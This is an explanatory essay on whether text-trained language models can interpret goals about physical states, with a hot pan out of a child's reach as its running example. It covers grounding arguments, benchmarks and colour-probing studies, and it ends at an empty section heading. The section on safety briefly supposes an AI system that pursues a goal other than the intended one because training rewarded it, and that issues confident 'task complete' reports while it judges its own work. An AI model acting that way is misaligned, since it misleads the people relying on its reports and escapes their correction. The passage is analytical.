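# Can text-trained models correctly interpret goals about physical world states?

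## What it means to misread a goal about the physical world

An instruction such as "leave the hot pan where the child can't reach it" describes a state of the world. A person who gives it to a household robot wants the pan to end up out of the child's reach, and any series of movements that achieves this will do. An instruction's goal state is the set of conditions that must hold in the world for the instruction to count as carried out. A system that leaves the pan on a footstool has not carried out the instruction, even if it reports in perfect English that the pan is safely out of reach.

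Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn an instruction like this into a plan. Much of what they have learned about pans, heat and children comes from text. Can a model that learned that way, without eyes or hands, get the goal state wrong, and how would an observer find out?

### Where the instruction can fail

There are four places where things can go wrong with the pan.

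One way to misread a goal is to misunderstand its words. To do anything useful with "reach", a model needs some internal quantity that varies with height, distance and arm length. If training had taught it only which words tend to appear near "reach" in text (reach a goal, reach an agreement, reach for the salt), it would have trouble even before it had to apply the word to a particular kitchen.

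A system that understands the words of a goal still has to work out which conditions count as success. If the goal is to put a hot pan out of a child's reach, the pan has to be higher or farther away than the child can reach, even from a chair the child drags over, and it has to stay there for as long as it is hot. The handle shouldn't stick out over the edge of the counter, and the person presumably still wants dinner, which rules out the locked bin in the yard. The instruction states none of these conditions. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on household tasks in simulators, gives a simpler example, in which "put the turkey on the table" means putting the turkey on a plate and the plate on the table. The models tested often ignored unstated conditions of this sort, which the paper attributes to reporting bias, the tendency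 of people to leave the obvious unsaid.

The system then has to match the words to the right things in the scene. There may be two pans on the stove, only one of them hot, and two children in the house, one of them a ten-year-old who is doing the cooking. Mistakes in this matching are easy to confuse with mistakes in perception. A system that moves the cold pan because its camera missed the hot one has made a perception mistake, but if its description of the scene included both pans, it misread the instruction. An experimenter can rule out perception mistakes by giving the model a written list of everything in the room.

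The last stage is planning and carrying out the movement. The gripper may slip, the arm may not reach as high as the shelf, or the planned path may run through a row of glasses. A robot that fails at this stage has understood the goal correctly but not achieved it.

Word meaning, success conditions and matching all belong to the step that Li and colleagues call goal interpretation. They write it as a function, G: ⟨s₀, l_g⟩ → g. Here s₀ is the starting scene, given as a set of objects with their properties and relations; l_g is the instruction in English; and g is the goal, expressed in a formal language that a planning program could take as input. The scene is an input because the same sentence specifies different goal states in different kitchens. Misreading a goal means getting g wrong, which happens before anything to do with movement.

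The distinctions within goal interpretation are unclear. The chair could be part of what "reach" means or an extra condition that a sensible listener adds, but the answer matters little. The distinction between interpretation and movement matters more because the two kinds of error need different fixes. For example, a better gripper won't help a robot that has misinterpreted which shelf is meant.

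A robot's failure doesn't show which part of the system went wrong. Suppose a robot told to put a pan out of the child's reach leaves it on a low table. The model may have a poor notion of "reach", or it may have failed to account for children climbing or taken "the child" to be the ten-year-old. It may also have correctly chosen the high shelf, but the arm couldn't lift the pan that far. Success is hardly more informative. If the high shelf is the only free surface in the kitchen, a robot that took the instruction to mean "put the pan down somewhere" will pass. Li and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for relying on a final success rate, which made it hard to pinpoint the missing ability. They instead gave the language model one step at a time and used existing data or tools for the others.

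### What a text-trained model has learned from

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Developers train it by having it predict each next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, according to NVIDIA. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "the pan was too hot to touch" and the model gave "touch" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty.

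The penalty doesn't refer to pans, but facts about pans can still lower it. People who write about pans mostly have real ones in mind, so a model that keeps track of which things are hot will predict their sentences better. Other facts barely affect word prediction, and training can leave odd gaps in what a model learns about them. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BERT, a small text-only model from 2018 that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Given a sentence saying that hummingbirds are the (blank) birds in the world, BERT assigned "largest" a probability of 0.47 and "smallest" 0.13. A plausible reason is that the two words appear in much the same sentences, so text does little to distinguish them. BERT's error is poor evidence about the models of 2026, but the pattern is still relevant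 to physical goals, because "within reach" and "out of reach" also appear in similar sentences despite having opposite meanings.

Yang and colleagues link errors of this kind to a lack of grounding. Grounding is a connection between a word and the thing it stands for that does not depend only on other words. A child who has touched a hot stove has this connection for the word "hot". Philosophers and linguists have long disputed whether text alone could supply grounding and whether a model needs it to interpret goals correctly.

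Next-word training is the first stage. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) describes a second stage, in which it trains the model on question-answer pairs that its researchers write or generate automatically. This training helps turn a program that continues text into one that responds to instructions. In the strict sense, a text-trained model is a language model trained only on text in both stages.

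Text covers a great deal, though, including recipes, accident reports, chess games in notation, program code, tables of coordinates and photo captions. It contains a fair amount about the visible world, but only as somebody described it. It doesn't include the photographs themselves, sound or recordings of robots at work.

As the model processes an instruction, each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for it, often thousands of them. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with the input while the parameters stay fixed, so if the model represents anything about this particular pan in this particular kitchen, it does so in the activations. Researchers can record them and test whether they encode a given fact, such as where an object is.

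### Which current models are text-trained

Models can be ordered by what they learned from, starting with those trained on text alone. Vision-language models (VLMs) come next, having also learned from images. Developers often make one by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process much as it processes words. VLMs specialised for robots follow. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July, as a model for visual, spatial and temporal understanding that can also direct tools and detect whether a task has succeeded. The order ends with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements.

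Most of the leading systems are no longer text-only models because they now take images, though they are still some way from interpreting them reliably. On Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test with 161 tasks about scientific images, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 tasks (64%) right on all three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 101, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60%.

The text-only models that are still close to the best are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. DeepSeek released V4 in Pro and Flash versions in April 2026 and lists text as its only modality. The official version of V4 Pro came out on August 13, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), and NVIDIA lists text as that version's only input too. The newest is Ergo, an open-weights model for software engineering and agent work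 that Amazon (2026) introduced on December 1. It accepts no images, screenshots or diagrams, according to *Ergo*, an entry on the software listing site TrustList.

These models are current. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Amazon reports 74.2% for Ergo and 71.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra leads 80.8% to 65.4% on the software tasks that Amazon keeps private.

Any of these models may have been trained on more than text. "Text-only" in a product listing refers to what the model accepts, and a developer could train on images and then release a model without image input. DeepSeek describes its pre-training data as public internet information and licensed datasets, and does not state that all of it was text, though probably nearly all of it was. Some text on the internet presumably also comes from models that process images, so even an all-text dataset may contain some information derived from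 images. A strict test of what text can teach would need a model whose training data is fully documented, and the strongest models lack that documentation.

The text-only group may also be shrinking. In August, DeepSeek released an experimental multimodal version of V4 Flash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). V4 is also no longer the company's latest series. The Chinese-language report 凤凰网's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026) dates V4.1 Flash, which has an entirely new architecture, to September 17.

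Text-trained models tend to become components of models that also read images, as DeepSeek's V4 Flash did. LayerLens, a catalogue of models, describes the image-reading version as the V4 Flash backbone with a vision encoder added, and rates its text abilities as equal to the original's. Yang and colleagues selected six pairs in which developers had built a vision-language model on top of a text-only one, such as Qwen2-VL on Qwen2, to compare the two and see what the images had added.

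Models trained only on text are now mainly studied in research or used as parts of larger systems. They still matter for robots. If a text-only model learned a slightly wrong notion of "reach", a system built on it starts with that notion, and researchers have to measure whether training on images then corrects it. Some systems also use a camera only to produce a written description of the scene, which they pass to a language model without the picture. In those systems, the goal state depends on how the language model interprets the description.

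### Why a misread goal bears on safety

People usually notice when a robot's movement fails, such as when it drops a pan. A misread goal can be harder to notice because the robot may carry out the wrong task well. For example, a robot's model might take "where the child can't reach it" to mean out of reach from where the child is standing now. The robot carries the pan steadily across the room, sets it down level on a low table by the far wall, and reports that the task is complete. The report is correct under the model's reading of the goal, but the child can walk to the table and reach the pan.

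A final check may not help if the same model sets the goal and judges the outcome, which is a natural arrangement when success detection is among the model's jobs. If the model omitted climbing and walking from the goal, it will probably omit them from the inspection too. The message "task complete" then shows only that the kitchen matches the model's reading of the instruction, but a parent will take it to mean more.

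Physical skill makes misreading a goal worse in one respect, because a capable robot reliably reaches the wrong end state, while a clumsy one often fails to get there. People also stop watching robots that rarely drop things. The same skill may come with better interpretation of instructions, since a model that can plan a route through a busy kitchen may well work out what the user meant, or ask. But that depends on whether goal interpretation improves as fast as planning and movement, which can't be determined from a success rate that combines all three.

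AI safety researchers also worry that a system may represent the intended goal state correctly but pursue something else because its training rewarded something else. This can be hard to distinguish from misreading the goal, since both failures end in the wrong state and a confident report. It helps to have the system list, before it moves, the conditions that must hold at the end. If the list leaves out the chair, the system has probably misread the goal. If the list includes the chair but the pan still ends up beside the chair, the error occurred after the system interpreted the goal.

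## What text can and cannot teach in principle

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. A learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up characters and find only more characters. They could memorise the whole book without finding out that one of the strings stands for a pan. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's question of how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

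Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the grounding problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, in which sensory representations would ground a small set of elementary symbols and the system could then compose the rest from those. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. So even on Harnad's view, a learner can get a great deal from text if it starts with some sensory grounding.

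A language model works with vectors, called activations, instead of dictionary entries. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that using vectors makes no difference by itself, because numbers computed from text are no more connected to physical objects, such as pans, than the characters in the text are.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut.

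The story claims that the octopus means nothing by its messages and that the islanders would eventually find it out. Only the second claim matters much for a household robot, because whether it puts a pan on the right shelf doesn't depend on whether its words mean anything. That second claim has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the catapult one, and in their own version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The octopus also had much less information than a language model, since two people chatting have little reason to explain coconuts to each other. But a plausible answer can still be wrong, and a catapult built from one might not work.

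### What true statements can recover

Bender and Koller made the same argument about programming languages. They argued that a learner that sees only source code, and never sees a program run, could not learn what the code does. But programmers also write assertions into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and they usually expect these to hold. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much of the code's meaning a learner could recover from such assertions.

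They write the value of an expression e in a context κ as ⟦e | κ⟧. The context is the text around the expression. The learner can put questions to an oracle, an imaginary source of perfectly reliable answers:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner picks two expressions and a context and finds out whether the expressions have the same value there. From a finite number of these answers, it must build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if, in every context where two expressions both make sense, comparing their representations correctly shows whether they have the same value.

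Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches one that the oracle marks as equal to the expression, then uses that string's position as the representation. If "4" comes before every other way of writing four, then "4" and "2+2" both get the position of "4", and no expression with a different value gets it.

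The learner can now match "2+2" with "4", but it has not learned what four is. Its representations capture only which expressions have the same value and which have different values. In mathematical terms, they match the values up to isomorphism.

The proof of impossibility concerns languages where an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues define a family of small Python-like languages, each with a hidden number m that may be infinite. A function returns True if n, a number written in the program, is less than m. Suppose the learner asks whether the function equals True when n is 10, 500 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. Then m could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. Any finite list of questions leaves the same doubt, because an m one larger than the biggest n on the list gives the same answers as an infinite m. The learner therefore forms the same representations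 for both languages, and they must be wrong for one of them.

This result supports only limited conclusions. A single mistake in a single context counts as failure, a standard that no person meets either. The result also depends on n having no limit. If programs have a maximum size, a binary search finds m in a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with the largest n. Values in these languages depend only on the surrounding text, whereas what "the hot pan" refers to depends on the kitchen. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

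Senses wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because a learner who could run the programs and watch the output would still see only finitely many cases, and m could be one larger than the last of them. Being able to check each case when it comes up would help. A robot looking at the kitchen can do this, and so, to some extent, can a text-trained model given a full written description of the room.

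### Swapped and rotated worlds

Matching the pattern may be enough if, as Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. They say the octopus argument wrongly assumes that reference determines meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the view applies most naturally to logical words such as "and" and "not", which don't refer to anything in the world. But instructions to robots contain many words that refer to physical things and their properties, such as "left", "red" and "pan".

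The relations do not settle what some of these words refer to. Suppose f assigns a thing to each word so that every sentence in a body of text is true, and π rearranges the things while preserving every relation the text mentions. Then f followed by π also makes every sentence true, and the text gives no reason to prefer either assignment.

Take a square grid and four words for its sides: north, east, south and west. The text states that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that every other pair is adjacent. North could be any of the four sides. South is then the side across from it, and east can be either of the two that remain, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 readings. Now somebody points at the top of the grid and says "north". Two readings survive:

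```
.  N  .        .  N  .
W  .  E        E  .  W
.  S  .        .  S  .
```

Pointing at the right-hand side and saying "east" rules out the grid on the right. An anchor is an example like this one, which ties a word directly to a thing. The choice of anchors matters, as the table shows.

| Anchors given | Readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| North is the top | 2 |
| North is the top, south is the bottom | 2 |
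| North is the top, east is the right | 1 |

Colours work similarly. Suppose a text describes twelve evenly spaced hues on a circle only by which ones are neighbours. The description then has 24 possible readings, made up of twelve rotations and a mirror image of each. Pointing at red leaves two readings. Then pointing at a second hue leaves one, unless that hue is directly opposite red.

Real text is less symmetrical than this. Yellow is lighter than blue, so a rotation that turns yellow into blue makes some sentences false. Swapping left and right would also make "most people are right-handed" and "English runs from left to right" false, but both come out true again if the mirror reverses the hands and the books as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general problem that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something outside the network has to pick out the one that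 fits our world. They add that mappings which preserve structure are trivially easy to find, so a match in structure alone cannot amount to reference.

If a model learned left and right the wrong way round, the error would not show while the model only exchanged words with people, because a request for the left shelf would still produce a sentence about the left shelf. It would first show when the model had to move a robot arm, and by then an engineer has usually specified which direction counts as positive x, which anchors the words to physical directions. Most household goals don't depend on words that could be swapped unnoticed. If "within reach" and "out of reach" changed places, stories about children grabbing things off counters would stop making sense. A model can still confuse the two phrases, as BERT did with "largest" and "smallest", but that would be a failure to learn something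 the text contains.

### Testing the idea with grids and colour codes

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few anchors are enough in practice. They used four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion), all trained on text. They put the anchors in the prompt and left the models' parameters unchanged.

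For directions, each example was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, followed by the word for its position. The words were either six spatial terms, such as "left" and "top", or the eight compass directions. For colours, each example was an RGB code, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, followed by one of 367 colour names.

The models might have seen grids and colour codes like these on the web, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the tests in altered worlds. In the rotated worlds, they turned every compass direction by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, swapped pairs such as left and right, and rotated the colours in RGB space. This preserves the relations between the words but makes memorised pairings wrong. In the random worlds, they shuffled the names, which also destroys the relations. A model that relies on relations should do about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original,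 and badly in the random ones.

In the easier task, the prompt had 20 examples covering all the words, and the model had to label a new grid. In the harder task, some words never appeared in the examples. For instance, the examples might show north, east and northeast, and the test would use south, west and southwest. For colours, the prompt had the six primary and secondary colours plus 57 others close to one of those six, such as shades of red, and the test used colours not close to that one. The table gives the share of correct first answers. Guessing means picking at random from the words in that set.

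| Task | Guessing | GPT-2 1.5B, original | GPT-3, original | GPT-3, rotated | GPT-3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, new grids | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions, new grids | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Spatial terms, withheld words | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Compass directions, withheld words | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Colours, withheld names | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

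GPT-3's results fit the symmetry argument. Rotation barely hurt its performance, but shuffling removed most of its advantage, so it was making some use of relations learned from text. When Patel and Pavlick gave it RGB codes without any examples, it named only 7.3% of the colours, which is also evidence against memorisation. The GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing on directions.

The scores are modest. On withheld words, GPT-3's first answer was wrong at least 70% of the time, though one of its top three answers was right for 64% of spatial terms and 60% of compass directions. It scored 0.42 on colours in an easier version, where the examples came from all over colour space. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When only exact matches counted, the score for withheld compass directions fell to 0.10, which is below guessing. GPT-3 scored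 only 0.12 on combined directions such as "northeast" when the prompt contained north, south, east and west but no combinations.

In principle, two labelled directions are enough to work out the rest of the compass. In the experiment, five examples were too few, and scores stopped improving at around 20 examples for directions and 60 for colours. Presumably the extra examples showed the model what the task was. The experiment used GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so its results don't establish limits for 2026 models.

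The anchors in this experiment were themselves text. Tying "red" to (255, 0, 0) connects it to a number that a screen can turn into red light, which is some way short of connecting it to red things. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that they chose domains with a good textual encoding and that more complex visual input would lose much of its detail as text. (Later work looks for colour structure directly in models' activations.)

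### Anchors borrowed from the people who wrote the text

A text-trained model's words may also refer to things in the world without examples in its prompt. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who handled the material. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is another link in that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) with a similar argument: we can refer to the mathematician Peano because our community has a history of using his name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference.

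Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, bears on Harnad's problem. Links to sensory representations aren't enough, because what connects those representations to the world still has to be explained. In a 2026 post on the final version of their paper, they set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped. Text satisfies the first condition, since people who live in the world wrote it. They rely mainly on fine-tuning to satisfy the second, because developers reward a model for accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so training keeps states that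 track the world.

This argument is stronger for some facts than for others. A person rating answers can look up the capital of France. If the model writes that a pan on the footstool is safely out of a child's reach, the rater can't check the scene and can only reward what sounds right. Training therefore probably selects less strongly for accuracy about physical arrangements than about facts in reference books, and a model's idea of "reach" could drift without anyone correcting it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's concepts may be partly "alien", tracking features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do.

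Others accept much of this description but reject the conclusion. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models bypass the problem. In their view, people connected words to things through perception, action and holding each other to account, and models use the patterns this left in text without connecting words to things themselves.

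Floridi and colleagues also define success by comparing two sets of propositions. For a user in situation h, P_human(h) contains those an ideally informed person could draw from reliable written content, and P_AI(h) contains those a reader takes from the model's output. The model succeeds when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning it adds nothing the person couldn't have supported. If several situations lead to the same prompt, a safe answer has to stay within what all of them support. For example, the parent of a toddler and the parent of a ten-year-old might type the same instruction about a hot pan. Without more information, the model can safely assert only what holds in both homes.

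The disagreement is over whether a connection that runs entirely through other people's words counts as the model's own. The uranium example suggests that it does, although a person who has only read about uranium has still handled other metals, while a text-trained model has never handled anything. The answer matters less than it might seem for whether a model misreads a goal, because both sides agree that text carries information about the world and that models use it. Floridi and colleagues expect this to work where the training text has enough consistent and accurate examples, and to fail, often gradually, where it doesn't.

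### What people leave out of text

The symmetry argument is about what would still be missing if writers had recorded all the relations. In practice they leave out a great deal. The oracle in the proof by Merrill and colleagues answers any question, however dull. Real writers try to say what is true, which makes text evidence about the world, but they also try to say no more than the reader needs, which produces reporting bias.

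How often an event appears in text depends on how often it happens multiplied by how likely people are to mention it, and a reader can't separate the two factors from the text alone. Suppose that people put down 1,000 hot pans, of which 990 stay put and 10 fall. If someone writes about one in every thousand pans that stay put and about half of those that fall, the text will contain about one account of a pan staying put and five of a pan falling. A reader who took these frequencies at face value would conclude that about 83% of pans fall, when the true figure is 1%.

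More text of the same kind doesn't fix reporting bias, because it leaves out the same things, and neither does linking the word "pan" to real pans. But models can recover much of what people leave unsaid. An accident report explains that the pan's handle was sticking out over the edge, and a leaflet for new parents spells out what adults would never tell each other. Because people bother to report when pans fall, a model can also infer that pans normally stay put. Reporting bias is therefore a practical limit, and its size has to be measured. Photographs and video should reduce it, because a camera aimed at the cook also records the counter under the pan, although people also choose what to film.

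### Where misread goals should turn up

If a text-trained model is in the position of Harnad's dictionary reader, it should misread physical words in general, and sensory training should reduce these errors broadly. Bender and Koller's octopus suggests that errors would instead be concentrated on objects and arrangements that nobody has described. The proof by Merrill and colleagues does not predict how often errors occur. At most, it is a reason to test expressions whose value changes with context, such as "the other shelf" or "high enough".

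If meaning lies in relations between concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, a model should interpret most goals correctly and make mistakes where the relations are sparse or symmetrical. Systematic mistakes, such as swapping left and right, should disappear after a few examples in the prompt, which an experiment can easily check.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a model's training history matters more than its senses. In the 2026 post, they argue that attaching a language model to a robot body adds no new reference by itself, but they see more promise in systems whose training couples perception, action and success. On their account, a model's interpretation of "out of reach" could match ours in ordinary kitchens but differ in unusual ones. Floridi and colleagues also expect failures in unfamiliar situations, but they don't think current kinds of cameras or robot arms would supply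 the missing grounding.

Reporting bias should cause mistakes like forgetting the plate under the turkey. The model would use the word "reach" correctly and choose a sensible shelf, but leave the handle sticking out over the edge.

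## Reading colour from a model's activations

A text-trained model has learned about colours only from words. If meaning lies partly in relations between words, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, the model may still represent colours in the right arrangement, with orange between red and yellow and turquoise near blue. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's arrangement with the one people see, which psychologists have measured.

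The usual map of perceived colour is CIELAB, a space that locates each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate how different two colours look. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) put the smallest difference that people notice under controlled conditions at about 2.3 units. They ask whether a model's activations for colour words match this map.

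### Probes, similarity analysis and shuffled labels

A probe is a small predictor that an experimenter trains to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. The experimenter runs a colour word through the model, records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h, and predicts the colour's coordinates with

ŷ = hW + b

where W is a table of weights and b holds one constant per coordinate. In the larger version of BERT, h has 1,024 numbers and ŷ has three, so W contains 3,072 weights. The experimenter adjusts W and b on some of the colours until the predictions are close to the true coordinates, then tests the probe on colours left out of the fitting. The language model itself doesn't change. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the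 average scores 0.

With thousands of weights and only a few hundred colours, a probe might do well by memorising each colour's coordinates. The standard check is a control task in which the experimenter randomly shuffles the coordinates, so that a bright red might get those of a dull green, and fits the probe again. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real coordinates minus its score on the shuffled ones. High selectivity means the probe has found a pattern that links the activations to the colours.

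Similarity analysis needs no fitting. The experimenter ranks every pair of colour words by how similar their activations are, ranks the same pairs by how close the colours are in CIELAB, and compares the two rankings. Red is closer to orange than to green in CIELAB, so the rankings agree on this comparison if the activations for "red" are also more similar to those for "orange" than to those for "green". Kendall's τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons. It is 1 when the rankings match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.3 means that about 65% of the comparisons agree, compared with 50% by chance.

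Neither similarity analysis nor a linear probe can detect that a model's colour circle is rotated. Similarity analysis compares only the distances between colours, which rotation doesn't change, and a linear probe learns from its colour labels to correct for the rotation.

### Colour in BERT and its contemporaries

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tried these methods on three text-only models of the time: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The colours were the 330 chips of the Munsell chart, a standard set of samples. In an earlier study, 51 people had named every chip in their own words, using 122 terms in total. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common terms. They fed the models each term alone, in sentences from the web, and in fixed templates such as "the skirt is red".

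They compared the models with two baselines. One was a count of which words appear within one, two or three words of each colour term, adjusted for how common the words are. The other was fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The table shows the results, with BERT and ELECTRA at their best layer on the template sentences.

| Source of the word vectors | Similarity analysis (τ) | Linear probe (selectivity) |
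|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The highest τ in the study was 0.33, for RoBERTa's best layer on colour terms with no sentence around them, but the average across layers in that set-up was near zero.

Abdou and colleagues concluded that text alone can teach an approximation of the colour space, and the table supports them. It also shows that a count of neighbouring words already contained most of what the probe found. This means that text does contain information about colour, but it makes the probe scores poor evidence that BERT itself had inferred anything about colour.

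There is a further reason to distrust the right-hand column. The probe had to predict the coordinates of chips, and a chip has no activations, so Abdou and colleagues gave each one the average of the vectors for the names people had used. Suppose 34 of the 51 people called a chip "blue" and 17 called it "green". The probe then computes

(⅔ v_blue + ⅓ v_green)W = ⅔ v_blue W + ⅓ v_green W

Even without the constant b, W can generally send each of the 18 words' vectors to any chosen point, because each vector has over a thousand numbers. If W sends "blue" to the middle of the blues and "green" to the middle of the greens, this chip lands a third of the way from blue to green, which is about right. The predictions would be just as good if the word vectors were random numbers, because the information comes from the 51 people who looked at the chips. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this problem,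 since it would ruin the predictions from random vectors too. A baseline of random vectors would have revealed it, but both of the study's baselines came from text.

Similarity analysis avoids this problem because random vectors have no consistent pattern of similarities. Its scores are therefore the better evidence, although they are lower. They are reliably above zero for most set-ups, even with only 18 words, and the effect disappears when the colours are shuffled. The scores are hardly higher for BERT than for fastText.

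Some details fit what one would expect of a learner that has only text. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched the colour space less well, and terms that modify many different nouns matched it better. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the things people talk about tend to be warm-coloured while backgrounds are blue and green. How often a term appeared in plain assertions like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference, which counts slightly against the idea that learners recover meaning from text through assertions.

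### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The trouble with the 0.76 is general. A probe score means little until one knows how much of it comes cheaply. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed reading every score against two reference points. The floor is what a declared set of simple features of the input already predicts. The ceiling is what the full input could predict, and no probe can do better on average, because a model's activations contain nothing about the fact that wasn't in its input. The gap between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

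U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a model reads short kitchen stories, and a probe predicts from its activations whether a drawer is open at the end of each story. Half the drawers are open, and the probe is right 85% of the time. That 85% means something quite different in each of the three invented collections of stories below.

| Stories | Floor | Ceiling | U for a probe at 0.85 |
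|---|---|---|---|
| The last word about the drawer is usually "opened" or "shut", and a program that looks only for these words gets 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Both words appear equally often whatever the outcome, so the program is down to guessing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| As in the row above, but a fifth of the stories don't settle the matter, and even a perfect reader has to guess those | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

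Headroom shrinks when the simple features are nearly enough to predict the answer, as in the first row, or when the answer isn't in the text, as in the third. Garg proves bounds for both cases and tests the method on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies, a task where the reference points are known exactly. When the data changed, one probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the fall in R² didn't indicate that the network's representation had become worse.

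Garg also calculated floors for some well-known probes of language models. One set predicts a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that uses only the words and phrases in the conversation gets 92 to 98%, so the probes' accuracy shows almost nothing about the model, at least on these conversations, whose invented users were written to reveal the attributes. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on statements comparing numbers, reached 97% on Spanish translations, against a floor of 49%. The results for place names and the board game Othello are mixed.

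In Abdou and colleagues' results, ELECTRA scores 0.78, which gives a U of about 0.2 with co-occurrence counts (0.72) as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. This estimate is rough because selectivity isn't quite R² and the true ceiling must be below 1, since the names people give a chip don't determine its exact colour. A lower ceiling would raise U somewhat.

One weakness of the method is the choice of floor. The experimenter has to decide which features count as simple, and choosing weak ones inflates U. Garg recommends stating the choice before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single one is the obvious choice.

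A probe score, with or without a floor, doesn't show that the model uses the information. The experimenter builds the probe after the model is finished, so the probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, a model could have "the drawer is open" in its activations and still answer questions about the drawer by some other route. Testing for use requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes with them. Neither Garg's method nor any of the probing studies of colour discussed here does this. A floor can still show when a probe has found too little to be worth intervening on.

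### Messier colour words and newer models

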